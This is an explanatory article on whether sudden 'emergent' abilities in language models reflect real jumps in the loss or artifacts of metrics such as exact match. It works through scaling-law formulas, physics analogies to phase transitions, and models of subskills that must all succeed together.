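# Sudden abilities in solvable models: jumps in the loss and jumps made by the metric

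## What is measured, and what "sudden" can mean

In machine learning, an emergent ability is one that small or lightly trained models lack, that larger or longer-trained models have, and that seems to appear suddenly. Most examples come from language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token of a text (a word, a piece of a word or a single digit). For example, a small language model asked to add three-digit numbers fails almost every time, and so do models with several times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). After one more increase in size, the model gets most of the sums right.

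There are two competing kinds of explanation for sudden abilities. In the first, the network's error falls abruptly because the network switches from a poor way of doing the task to a good one. In the second, the error falls smoothly, and the suddenness comes from how people turn the error into a score, or from a task that needs several component abilities (subskills) to succeed together. It is hard to choose between these explanations using large language models, because every point on the curve requires a training run and nobody can calculate what the curve should look like. Solvable models are learning problems simple enough that the curve can be derived mathematically.

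### Four scores for one answer

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the token that really came next, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and certainty gives 0. Read backwards, the relation is

$$p = \exp(-\text{loss}),$$

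and this is how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, get from a loss curve to the chance of one correct token. For a single token the relation is exact. Averages need more care: two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean loss of 1.20, and exp(−1.20) is 0.30, well below the ordinary average of 0.5. Many solvable models use mean squared error as their loss instead, the average squared gap between the network's output and the right value.

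Suppose a model is given the question 47 + 85, with each digit of the answer as one token. It assigns probability 1 to the correct first and last digits of 132, but splits the probability for the middle digit among 3, which is correct, 2, which results from omitting the carry, and 4, which results from adding the carry twice. There are at least four ways to score the model's answer.

The loss is the one just given. Exact match is 1 if every token of the answer is right and 0 otherwise; we assume for now that the model always writes its most likely digit. The multiple-choice grade needs a list of options, say 132 and 122, and is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same list but depends on the probabilities themselves, not only on which is highest. With two options, we rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and the score is the squared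 difference between 1 and the right option's probability, so lower is better.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 / 2 / 4 | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.20 / 0.35 |
| Loss on the middle digit | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss and the Brier score improve at every step. The other two scores sit at 0 and then switch, and they don't even switch at the same model, because 142 is a rival answer under exact match and isn't on the multiple-choice list. Nothing special happens inside the network at either point. The switch in exact match also owes something to the way the model writes its answer. If a program drew each digit at random according to the model's probabilities, exact match on this question would average 0.20, 0.30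 and 0.45, a gradual climb. (With doubt about several digits the probabilities multiply, which makes exact match steep for a different reason.)

### How the dispute arose

The standard definition, from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), is that an ability is emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. The paper also describes the typical curve, in which performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random, so that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the curve of the small models. On one set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at 68 billion.

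Those arithmetic problems belong to BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests released the same year. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the benchmark's creators introduced a measure of steady improvement with scale ("linearity") and one of sudden improvement ("breakthroughness"). Tasks such as identifying chemical elements and detecting figures of speech scored high on breakthroughness. The creators also noticed that the jumps disappeared with smoother scores that gave partial credit.

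Researchers have suspected the metrics since sudden abilities were first reported. Wei and colleagues also warned that exact match on long answers could make many small improvements look like emergence. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the cross-entropy was already improving at model sizes where the official score was still flat. But they did not think the choice of metric explained everything. On three tasks the rise remained under scores that give partial credit, and many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

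A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into a general claim. They argued that the researcher's choice of metric makes abilities seem emergent, and that test sets that are too small contribute. A test of 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy of 0.1%, for example, so a weak model appears to have no ability. In a hand-made list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, they found that over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The strength of this evidence depends on how common those metrics are across the benchmark. As more direct evidence, they re-scored the same model outputs with different metrics, which made several published jumps look smooth. They concluded that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for the published cases, but said they had not shown that language models are incapable of emergence.

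### Jump, steep change, steep score

Much of the argument does not distinguish between three kinds of plotted curve. In each, the horizontal axis shows the control variable, which is the quantity the experimenter increases (training time, amount of data, or model size).

A **jump** is a true discontinuity. The error has one value just below a threshold and a different value just above it, and measuring at finer intervals reveals no values in between.

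A **steep change** is fast but continuous. For example, an error might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 between training steps 10,000 and 10,200. The fall looks vertical on a plot of a million steps but gradual on a plot of those 200. The transition width is the range of the control variable over which a score goes from 10% to 90% of its final value. This width is positive for a steep change and zero for a jump.

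Alternatively, the underlying error changes smoothly, and a steep scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced this effect with autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then changed the score to the share of images whose squared error was below a fixed cutoff. For suitable cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

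We often can't distinguish these using published curves for large models, if only because the points are so far apart. Berti and colleagues cite results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last two models differ in size by a factor of thirteen, and any of the three curves could pass through that gap.

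### Why a finite network has no true jump

Physicists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did, and a magnet is a simple example. A basic model of a magnet has N atomic spins, each pointing up or down, in an external field h that favours up when h is positive and down when it is negative. The magnetisation m is the average direction of the spins, between −1 and +1. Physicists call m an **order parameter**, a single number that indicates which state a large system is in.

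To keep the sum short, suppose the magnet is so cold that all its spins agree. Only two arrangements are left: all up, with statistical weight $e^{Nh}$, and all down, with weight $e^{-Nh}$. The average magnetisation is then

$$m = \frac{e^{Nh} - e^{-Nh}}{e^{Nh} + e^{-Nh}} = \tanh(Nh).$$

In a weak field of h = 0.01, a single spin has an average magnetisation of 0.01, a hundred locked spins have 0.76, and ten thousand have a value indistinguishable from 1. Reversing the field changes the sign of each value. For any finite N, the magnetisation passes smoothly through zero as h changes sign, and the curve gets steeper as N grows. In the limit of infinite N, the magnetisation jumps from −1 to +1 at h = 0. This is a **first-order transition**, in which the system switches between two distinct competing states and the order parameter jumps. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*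 (Kadanoff, 2009) describes the same steepening in magnets whose spins can point in different directions. It contrasts first-order transitions with continuous ones, where the change is still abrupt but the order parameter does not jump.

Hohm (2026) explains in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* that every average in a finite system is a ratio of finite sums of exponentials. Such sums are continuous, so a discontinuity needs infinitely many terms. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) cautions that the argument rests on "widely applicable assumptions" and is not a rigorous theorem.

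The physicists' argument applies almost unchanged to networks, with weights in place of spins, if training is random in such a way that the probability of reaching each setting of the weights falls exponentially with the training error. A simpler argument covers ordinary gradient descent. Each step moves the weights a little, and the loss depends continuously on the weights, so with small enough steps the loss of a finite network changes gradually.

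There is an exception that affects the scores above. Always writing the most likely token amounts to setting the noise in the output to zero, so a tiny change in probabilities can flip the answer. Exact match on one question in one training run can therefore go from 0 to 1 in a single step. Different runs and different questions flip at different moments, though, and the average curve over many runs is continuous.

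The amount of data raises a further difficulty, because it comes in whole numbers, and a curve defined only at whole numbers cannot be discontinuous. Theorists therefore take a **large-size limit**, in which the input dimension N (also the number of weights in the simplest networks) and the number of training examples P both go to infinity at a fixed ratio α = P/N. One more example then changes α by only 1/N. A jump, in this strict sense, is a change in the average error that stays the same size while the step in α shrinks to zero. *Neural Networks*, a treatment of learning by statistical mechanics, notes that quantities such as the error also typically stop fluctuating in this limit, so a single run gives the same curve as the average over many runs.

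Taking the limit makes a jump possible but does not guarantee one. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) compares two versions of the perceptron, the simplest neural network. When the weights can take any value, the error on new examples falls smoothly with α, even in the limit. When each weight can only be +1 or −1, the error drops discontinuously at a critical α. Of these two changes, physicists would call only the discontinuous drop a phase transition. Wei and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any dramatic change in behaviour that could not have been predicted from smaller systems.

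### Three choices behind every curve

Whether an ability arrives suddenly is not a fact about the ability alone. Write M_s for the model at setting s of the control variable, D for the distribution from which the test questions x and right answers y come, and m for the scoring rule. What anyone plots is

$$A(s) = \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ from } D \text{ of } m(M_s, x, y).$$

Changing s, D or m can change the curve's shape. In the table of scores above, only m changed.

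Whether an ability looks sudden also depends on the control variable, the quantity on the horizontal axis. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion do not. No threshold in parameter count therefore holds across model families on those tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different architecture might explain the difference, in which case parameter count was the wrong variable to plot against. They also tried other variables, including training compute and the model's loss on ordinary text.

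The mix of questions in a test can also make steady progress look sudden, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and across three models of growing size the score on the easy half falls from 60% to 50% to 40% while the score on the hard half rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. The total is 35% for all three models. If still larger models improve on both halves, the total suddenly starts to rise. Plotting the hard half separately would show a steady rise from the beginning.

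A sudden-looking curve could have any of three causes. The first is a threshold in the score. The second is a transition that would be a true jump in an infinite system but becomes a steep slope in a finite one. Physicists use finite-size scaling to describe how that slope sharpens as the system grows. The third is a new internal mechanism, in which the network begins to compute the answer in a different way, for instance by finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copying what followed it.

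A jump in the loss and a jump made by the metric can occur together. A mechanism can form gradually over thousands of training steps and still produce an exact-match curve that jumps abruptly. It can also form through a rounded first-order transition. The loss then changes steeply too, and replacing exact match with a smoother score won't make the curve gradual.

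## Smooth token accuracy scored by exact match

The standard model of a jump made by the metric comes from Schaeffer and colleagues. In their model, the chance of getting one token right rises gradually as the network grows. The exact-match score rises steeply only because it requires every token in the answer to be right.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

When researchers train networks of one design at many sizes, the loss on new text usually falls as a power of the size, a regularity known as a neural scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows such a law within a model family:

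$$\text{loss}(N) = (c/N)^a,$$

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. Each doubling of N shrinks the loss by the same factor. The probability of one correct token is exp(−loss), so

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(c/N)^a\right).$$

Now suppose that the right answer has L tokens and that exact match demands all of them. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

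$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = \exp\left(-L\,(c/N)^a\right).$$

Requiring L correct tokens therefore has the same effect as multiplying the loss by L. This moves the rise to larger models but does not make it narrower on a logarithmic axis.

The contrasting score is token edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's answer into the right one. If the model only ever substitutes wrong tokens for right ones, the expected distance is about L(1−p), which is a straight line in p. (The formula really counts wrong positions. An answer of 2341 instead of 1234 is wrong in all four places, yet two edits repair it.)

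The table works this through for an invented family with c equal to one billion parameters and a equal to 1/2.

| Token accuracy p | Loss | Model size | Exact match, L = 1 | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 20 | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.1 billion | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 20 billion | 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 90 billion | 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
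| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 trillion | 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

Between 2.1 and 20 billion parameters, the model goes from ten mistakes to four on a 20-token answer, but exact match rises by only about one percentage point. Removing the last two mistakes adds almost 90 points. Exact match is $p^L$, which has slope $L p^{L-1}$, so with 20 tokens a small gain in p raises it about half a million times as much near p = 1 as at p = 0.5. Under edit distance, the same gain has the same effect at every p.

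### Zero successes in a hundred questions

In principle a tester could watch a score grow from 0.0001%, but a real test has a finite number of questions. With p = 0.5 and L = 10, exact match is 1/1024, so the probability that the model fails all of 100 questions is $(1023/1024)^{100}$, or about 91%. A model with p = 0.6 succeeds about six times as often, but still has a 55% chance of scoring zero. If both score zero, the plot shows two models that appear to have no ability and a third, with p = 0.9, that gets about 35 questions right. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the weakest model, the tester would need about 3,100 questions.

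*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by sampling many answers to each question. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers until a fixed number of them (one or two) pass, then divides that number by the number of samples to estimate the success rate. With up to 100,000 samples per question, the paper found that small models which looked incapable had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and that the rates improved steadily with size. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide such small differences.

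Their measurements also test the formula itself. If exact match equals exp(−C/N^a), with the answer's length absorbed into C, then taking the logarithm twice gives

$$\log(-\log(\text{exact match})) = \log C - a\log N,$$

which is a straight line in log N. They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted the law question by question, and used it to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the prediction was a success rate of 5.987% and the real value was 5.990%. Their other predictions were less exact. On a task of naming films from emoji, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, the same method gave 0.31% against a real 0.26%. Even so, a conventional test of a few hundred questions could hardly have told either number from zero.

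### One step per question

Multiple-choice grade needs a different explanation, because each question may require only one choice, with no long product of probabilities. The relevant margin is the log-probability of the right option minus the log-probability of the most probable wrong option. This margin can grow smoothly with model size, and the grade on a question switches when its margin passes zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark of this kind measures the probability that a continuous hidden score lies above a threshold.

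A real benchmark, however, averages over many questions, which may switch from wrong to right at different model sizes. Suppose 100 questions have switching points spread evenly, on a logarithmic axis, between 1 and 100 billion parameters. Ignoring lucky guesses, the average grade rises gradually, by about 15 points with every doubling in size. If all 100 questions switch between 9 and 11 billion, the average jumps from 0 to 100 in that narrow range. A steep average therefore requires both a step in the scoring rule and questions that are about equally hard for this family of models. The single step that Schaeffer and colleagues draw to illustrate an emergent ability represents one question, or a set of near-identical ones.

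### The three tests of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their account in three ways, starting with arithmetic. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two 2-digit numbers or added two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers generated answers both by always choosing the most likely token and by sampling tokens at random. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

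Next they generated more test questions to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. All four models beat chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as the $p^L$ model predicts. The results fit that model well, but they cover only four network sizes. The largest network is 26 times as big as the next, so a jump between those two sizes could go unnoticed. One to five digits is also a short range for recognising a geometric decline.

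Their second test analyzed BIG-Bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an emergence score devised by the benchmark's creators. The score divides the full range of the results by the typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step), with a minus sign if performance got worse. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50% give a score of 50, while an even climb from 0 to 50% in four steps gives 4. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 metrics ever produced high scores. Because a high score is only suggestive evidence of emergence, they also checked the hand-made list of claimed cases that the 92% figure comes from. It included only 4 of the 39 metrics.

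They also warned that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some would show a jump by luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). When the researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

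For the third test, they chose image recognition because nobody had reported jumps there, and tried to create some. Besides the autoencoders with an error cutoff, they trained small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits and transformers (the type of network behind language models) to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy per image rose smoothly with size in both. When they redefined success as classifying every image in a group correctly, the score rose suddenly instead. Group accuracy is again $p^L$, so a network that gets 50% of single images right gets a group of ten right 0.1% of the time, and one that gets 90% right manages 35%. The experiment shows that a metric alone can produce a sudden rise, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

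The sweeping claim about metric choice comes from the preprint. The version published at the NeurIPS conference makes a narrower claim, that metric choice is "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed abilities, and allows that others might be genuinely abrupt.

### How good are the smoother scores?

All of this evidence dates from 2023 and concerns models long out of date. The mathematics still holds, but the argument also depends on edit distance and the Brier score being fair measures of the same ability, and later researchers have challenged both measures.

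Edit distance can improve for reasons that have little to do with the task. A model that learns how long sums usually are, or which first digits are common, gets closer to the right answers without learning to carry. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task from BIG-Bench. Exact match rises late on this task, while edit distance improves at first and then stops improving. The paper also finds that edit distance distinguishes poorly between easy and hard questions and correlates only weakly with exact match. Wei and colleagues had already left this task out of their comparison of metrics because they thought exact match was the only sensible way to score it.

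But some scores that give partial credit still change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly, which weakens Wei and colleagues' evidence that three tasks stay emergent under such scores. One of the scores they used was BLEU, which compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the output with those in a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word sentence can match its reference perfectly and still score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, a version of ROUGE, the second score, also falls sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. They do not analyse the third, BLEURT.

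The Brier score has a subtler problem. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that it can improve without any improvement on the task, because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose two models ignore the question and choose among four options, each correct equally often. One always gives the options probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the other always gives them 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. Both always pick the first option and are right 25% of the time. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options, and it averages 1.02 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though it is no more accurate.

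Schaeffer returned to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured how closely the results of each scoring method correlated with training compute on individual questions, across five model families. On a set of hard science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the probabilities were rescaled so that the listed options added up to 1, that share dropped to about 40%. Converting the rescaled probabilities to Brier scores barely changed the share, and converting them to accuracy lowered it further.

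The wrong options make performance hard to predict. If the right one of four options has probability p = 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three have 0.2 each, and wrongly when one of them has the remaining 0.6. The outcome therefore can't be predicted from p alone. A continuous score here is smooth in principle but still hard to predict, whereas the 2023 paper had treated smoothness and predictability as going together.

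Scores based on the probability of the right answer have worked better for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models of 14 sizes on 25 different text collections. These continuous scores made several well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target model's compute.

### Errors that come together

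The formula $p^L$ assumes that each token of an answer is right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this "is not true", but keep the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones. They add in the appendix that the assumption of a constant error rate per token is also false.

If a program draws each token at random, the probability of answering a single question correctly is exactly the probability of the first right token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Replacing these different probabilities with one average p can make the result inaccurate.

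On a test with 20-token answers, a model might make no mistakes on half the questions and get each token right with probability 0.8 on the other half, perhaps those with many carries. Its average token accuracy is 0.9, so the formula gives an exact match of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The true figure is the average of 100% and 1.2%, or 51%. It is higher because the errors fall on the same questions, and exact match penalizes an answer with five mistakes no more than an answer with one. In the extreme case, where all tokens of an answer are right together or wrong together, exact match equals p for any length, and the metric adds no steepness. The more the errors cluster, the more of a sudden rise in exact match must come from p itself rather than from the metric.

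Differences between positions work in the opposite direction. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) trained several small networks on addition and found that mistakes were concentrated towards the end of the answer. On the last character, most of the designs stayed near chance throughout training, while two rose to high accuracy. If four digits are right 99% of the time and the last one 10% of the time, average accuracy is 0.81 and $p^5$ is 35%, but the product of the five accuracies is under 10%. Exact match then depends mostly on the hardest digit and little on the length of the answer, so a sudden rise in that digit's accuracy produces a sudden rise in exact match.

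We can also test independence by fixing the model and making the task longer, since $p^L$ with a constant $p$ predicts an exponential decline in accuracy. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* with GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models, without calculators or code. The tasks were replacing letters by a fixed rule, adding integers and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. The exponential law failed on all 19 combinations of model and task that they fitted. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then dropped faster than an exponential, reaching 50% at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps.

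Clustering of errors on hard questions can't explain that result, because it makes the decline slower than exponential. Mistakes caused by earlier mistakes in the written answer can't explain it either, because the first mistake is enough to fail exact match. The chance of that first mistake, per step, must therefore be higher in longer problems. Hou and colleagues say the mechanism is still an open question.

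*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small errors in the network's attention (the mechanism by which it picks out the relevant earlier tokens) accumulate over a long input, and a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. This gives an accuracy curve with two adjustable numbers, which stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls off as a power of length. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, the curve fitted the results in almost every case, whereas a model that assumed independent errors did not fit well. The curve failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fitted again when the prompt forced the model to add digit by digit using a fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

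Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only a few tokens in most long texts are real decision points, so L in the formula should count only those. Accuracy would then decline more slowly than exponentially as texts get longer, or stop declining if the number of decisions stops growing. The exponential may still apply to long sums, where every digit matters, and the slower decline to essays, where most words could be different.

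Exact match still gives a distorted picture of progress in all these cases, because a long answer needs many things to go right and a small improvement in token accuracy can still produce a large one in the score. But the score doesn't follow the $p^L$ curve exactly, so p and L alone are not enough to calculate how much of an observed jump is due to the metric.

### The loss that the model takes for granted

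The argument depends more on its starting assumption, that the loss falls smoothly, than on independence, the assumption critics discuss most. Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws to support smoothness, but those laws describe the average loss over large amounts of text. The loss on the tokens of one task may be a tiny part of that average. If digits in sums make up one token in 100,000, and the loss on them suddenly falls from 2.3 (guessing among ten digits) to 0.1, the average loss falls by about 0.00002, which is too small to notice on a scaling plot.

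Hu and colleagues found signs that some tasks depart from the smooth law. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require the model to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster and faster relative to the straight line the law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts per question, which left too few points to judge. Multiplying token probabilities can't produce this acceleration. If the tokens' losses fall at different speeds, the easy tokens improve first and the slow ones limit accuracy later, so the curve bends the other way. The evidence is thin, with 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters, and the curves were still continuous. But it shows that the power law needs checking on each task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks,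 concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases and not others, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores.

The formula $p^L$ can't distinguish those cases, because it applies to any loss curve. Suppose a network learns to carry, and its token accuracy $p$ jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 between two neighbouring model sizes. Exact match on five tokens then rises from 3% to 59%, just as it does when $p$ rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.9.

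## Smooth subskills that must all succeed together

Schaeffer and colleagues multiply the chances of getting separate tokens right. In a related account, the factors are the subskills a task requires. Adding 47 and 85 requires lining up the columns, adding single digits and carrying, and a network that can do only two of these gets the sum wrong. If a task needs ten subskills, a network with nine of them may score no better than a network with none. Each subskill can therefore improve gradually while the ability to do the whole task seems to appear suddenly.

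### A coin toss for each subskill

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, turned this idea into a toy model. A task needs n subskills. At every training step the network has a chance q of acquiring each subskill that it still lacks. It never loses a subskill, and no subskill affects another. The chance of still lacking a given subskill after t steps is $(1-q)^t$, so the chance of having all n is

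$$P(t) = \left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n.$$

Solving for the time at which P reaches a chosen level P* gives

$$t^* = \frac{\ln\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

With q = 0.01, the steps needed are roughly these:

| Subskills needed | P = 10% | P = 50% | P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

After 69 steps, a task with one subskill has a 1 in 2 chance of success, while a task with ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Going from 10 to 100 subskills delays success by only about 230 steps, because t* grows with the logarithm of n.

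Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for large n as much sharper, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 220 steps for one subskill and about 300 for ten or a hundred. With more subskills, the rise takes up a smaller share of the run, and the curve looks sudden mainly because of the long flat stretch before it.

The smooth curve also describes an average over many training runs. In a single run of the toy model, each subskill switches from absent to present in one step, and the ability to do the task appears in the same step as the last subskill. The toy model describes smooth subskills only if we read $1-(1-q)^t$ as an accuracy that grows gradually within one network.

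### Small blue triangles

The experiment that led to the toy model used diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Okawa and colleagues made 5,000 training pictures of simple objects with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The network received a short code specifying each picture's properties. The training set contained only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the network to generate the other four. The small blue triangle was the furthest from the training set because it differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

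Three trained classifiers, all simple, graded the pictures automatically. Each estimated the probability that a picture had the requested value of one property, and the score was the product of the three probabilities. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the training data, but the objects stayed mostly red until the tenth. Blue appeared around the twentieth pass in combinations one property away from the training set, and around the fortieth in small blue triangles. The multiplied score for small blue triangles rose suddenly, while an additive score from the same classifiers rose smoothly.

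This is weaker support for the toy model than it looks. The researchers did the multiplying themselves, after the network had produced its pictures, so the contrast between the two scores is the same kind of effect as the one in exact match. The three subskills also didn't arrive at similar times, as a common q would suggest. Shape and size came early and colour came last. Once two of three factors are close to 1, their product with the third is just the third, so most of the late rise in the score is the late rise in colour. (Most of the training pictures were red, which probably explains the delay.)

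Not every subskill responded gradually to more data. When the researchers varied the number of training pictures of one combination from 0 to 300, the ability to change colour appeared after about ten pictures, while the ability to change shape appeared only past a critical number. A check on celebrity photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties, gave the same order of learning with one exception. Okawa and colleagues suggest only that composition partially explains emergent abilities in large networks, and they warn against applying their results directly to them.

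### From single skills to pairs

Performance on tasks that combine skills doesn't have to rise suddenly. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) works out what the neural scaling laws imply for combinations of skills. It splits the loss into a part that would remain even in a perfect model, because most texts could continue in several ways, and the excess loss, which reflects the model's mistakes. Under the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the excess loss roughly halves when parameters and training text both grow tenfold, which takes about a hundred times as much compute.

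They then assume that understanding a passage takes k skills, drawn at random from a very long list, and that simple multiple-choice questions, such as whom a pronoun refers to, can test whether a model has understood the passage. They also assume that the average loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss. A model's competence at a skill is how well it answers the questions on passages that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is how well it answers those on passages that need both.

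The main step of the argument joins passages in random pairs. If a model makes a serious mistake on at most a fraction θ of passages, then at most a fraction 2θ of the double passages contain one. Each double passage needs 2k random skills, which we can regard as k random pairs of skills. Scaling the model up tenfold halves the loss, which brings the error rate on double passages back to θ. Pairs of skills have now taken the place of single skills, so any guarantee that held for single skills before the scale-up now holds for pairs. A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third extends it to groups of eight.

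If skills failed independently, the result would follow from simple arithmetic. When scaling cuts the failure rate per skill from 10% to 5%, a pair of skills fails 9.75% of the time, about as often as one skill did before. But Arora and Goyal's proof doesn't need independence. It allows the mistakes to fall on any set of passages, and uses the random links between skills and passages to show that these mistakes can cause only a limited share of the skills to fail. With 10,000 skills, there are about $10^{32}$ ways to pick eight in order, so a model that handles most groups of eight must be handling combinations that never occurred in its training text.

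Much of the argument depends on the random mixing of skills and on the assumption that the scaling law holds for the text in question. Arora and Goyal concede that their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within one kind of text, such as mathematics, even if the total loss falls smoothly. Their guarantee is a lower bound, so real models may improve faster. The guarantee covers most skills but not all, and only on text like the training text.

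They conclude that emergence is slow. On a logarithmic axis, the guaranteed curve for pairs of skills has the same shape as the curve for single skills, shifted by a factor of ten, much as a longer answer shifts the exact-match curve without narrowing it. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, agree that emergence in this sense involves no phase transition and propose a different model that has one.

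In Nayak and Varshney's model, advanced skills have prerequisites, and two skills become linked once they occur together often enough in the training text and the network has the prerequisites for both. They also assume that links are transitive, so a network that can combine A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. New links appear gradually as the training text grows. Near a threshold, most skills join into one connected cluster (a percolation transition), and the network can suddenly combine nearly all of them. Nayak and Varshney accept Schaeffer and colleagues' point that the metric matters, but they hold that the ability to combine skills itself goes through a true transition. Their result differs from Arora and Goyal's slow curve largely because Nayak and Varshney assume transitivity from the outset.

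### Where the multiplication happens

A product of subskills can arise in the scoring or inside the network, and the loss behaves differently in the two cases.

When every subskill shows in the output, as the digits of a sum or the properties of a picture do, the product is in the scorer. The log-loss turns the product of the n probabilities into a sum,

$$-\ln(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n) = -\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 - \cdots - \ln p_n,$$

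so an improvement in one subskill lowers the loss immediately, whatever the state of the others. If all the subskills improve smoothly, the loss does too.

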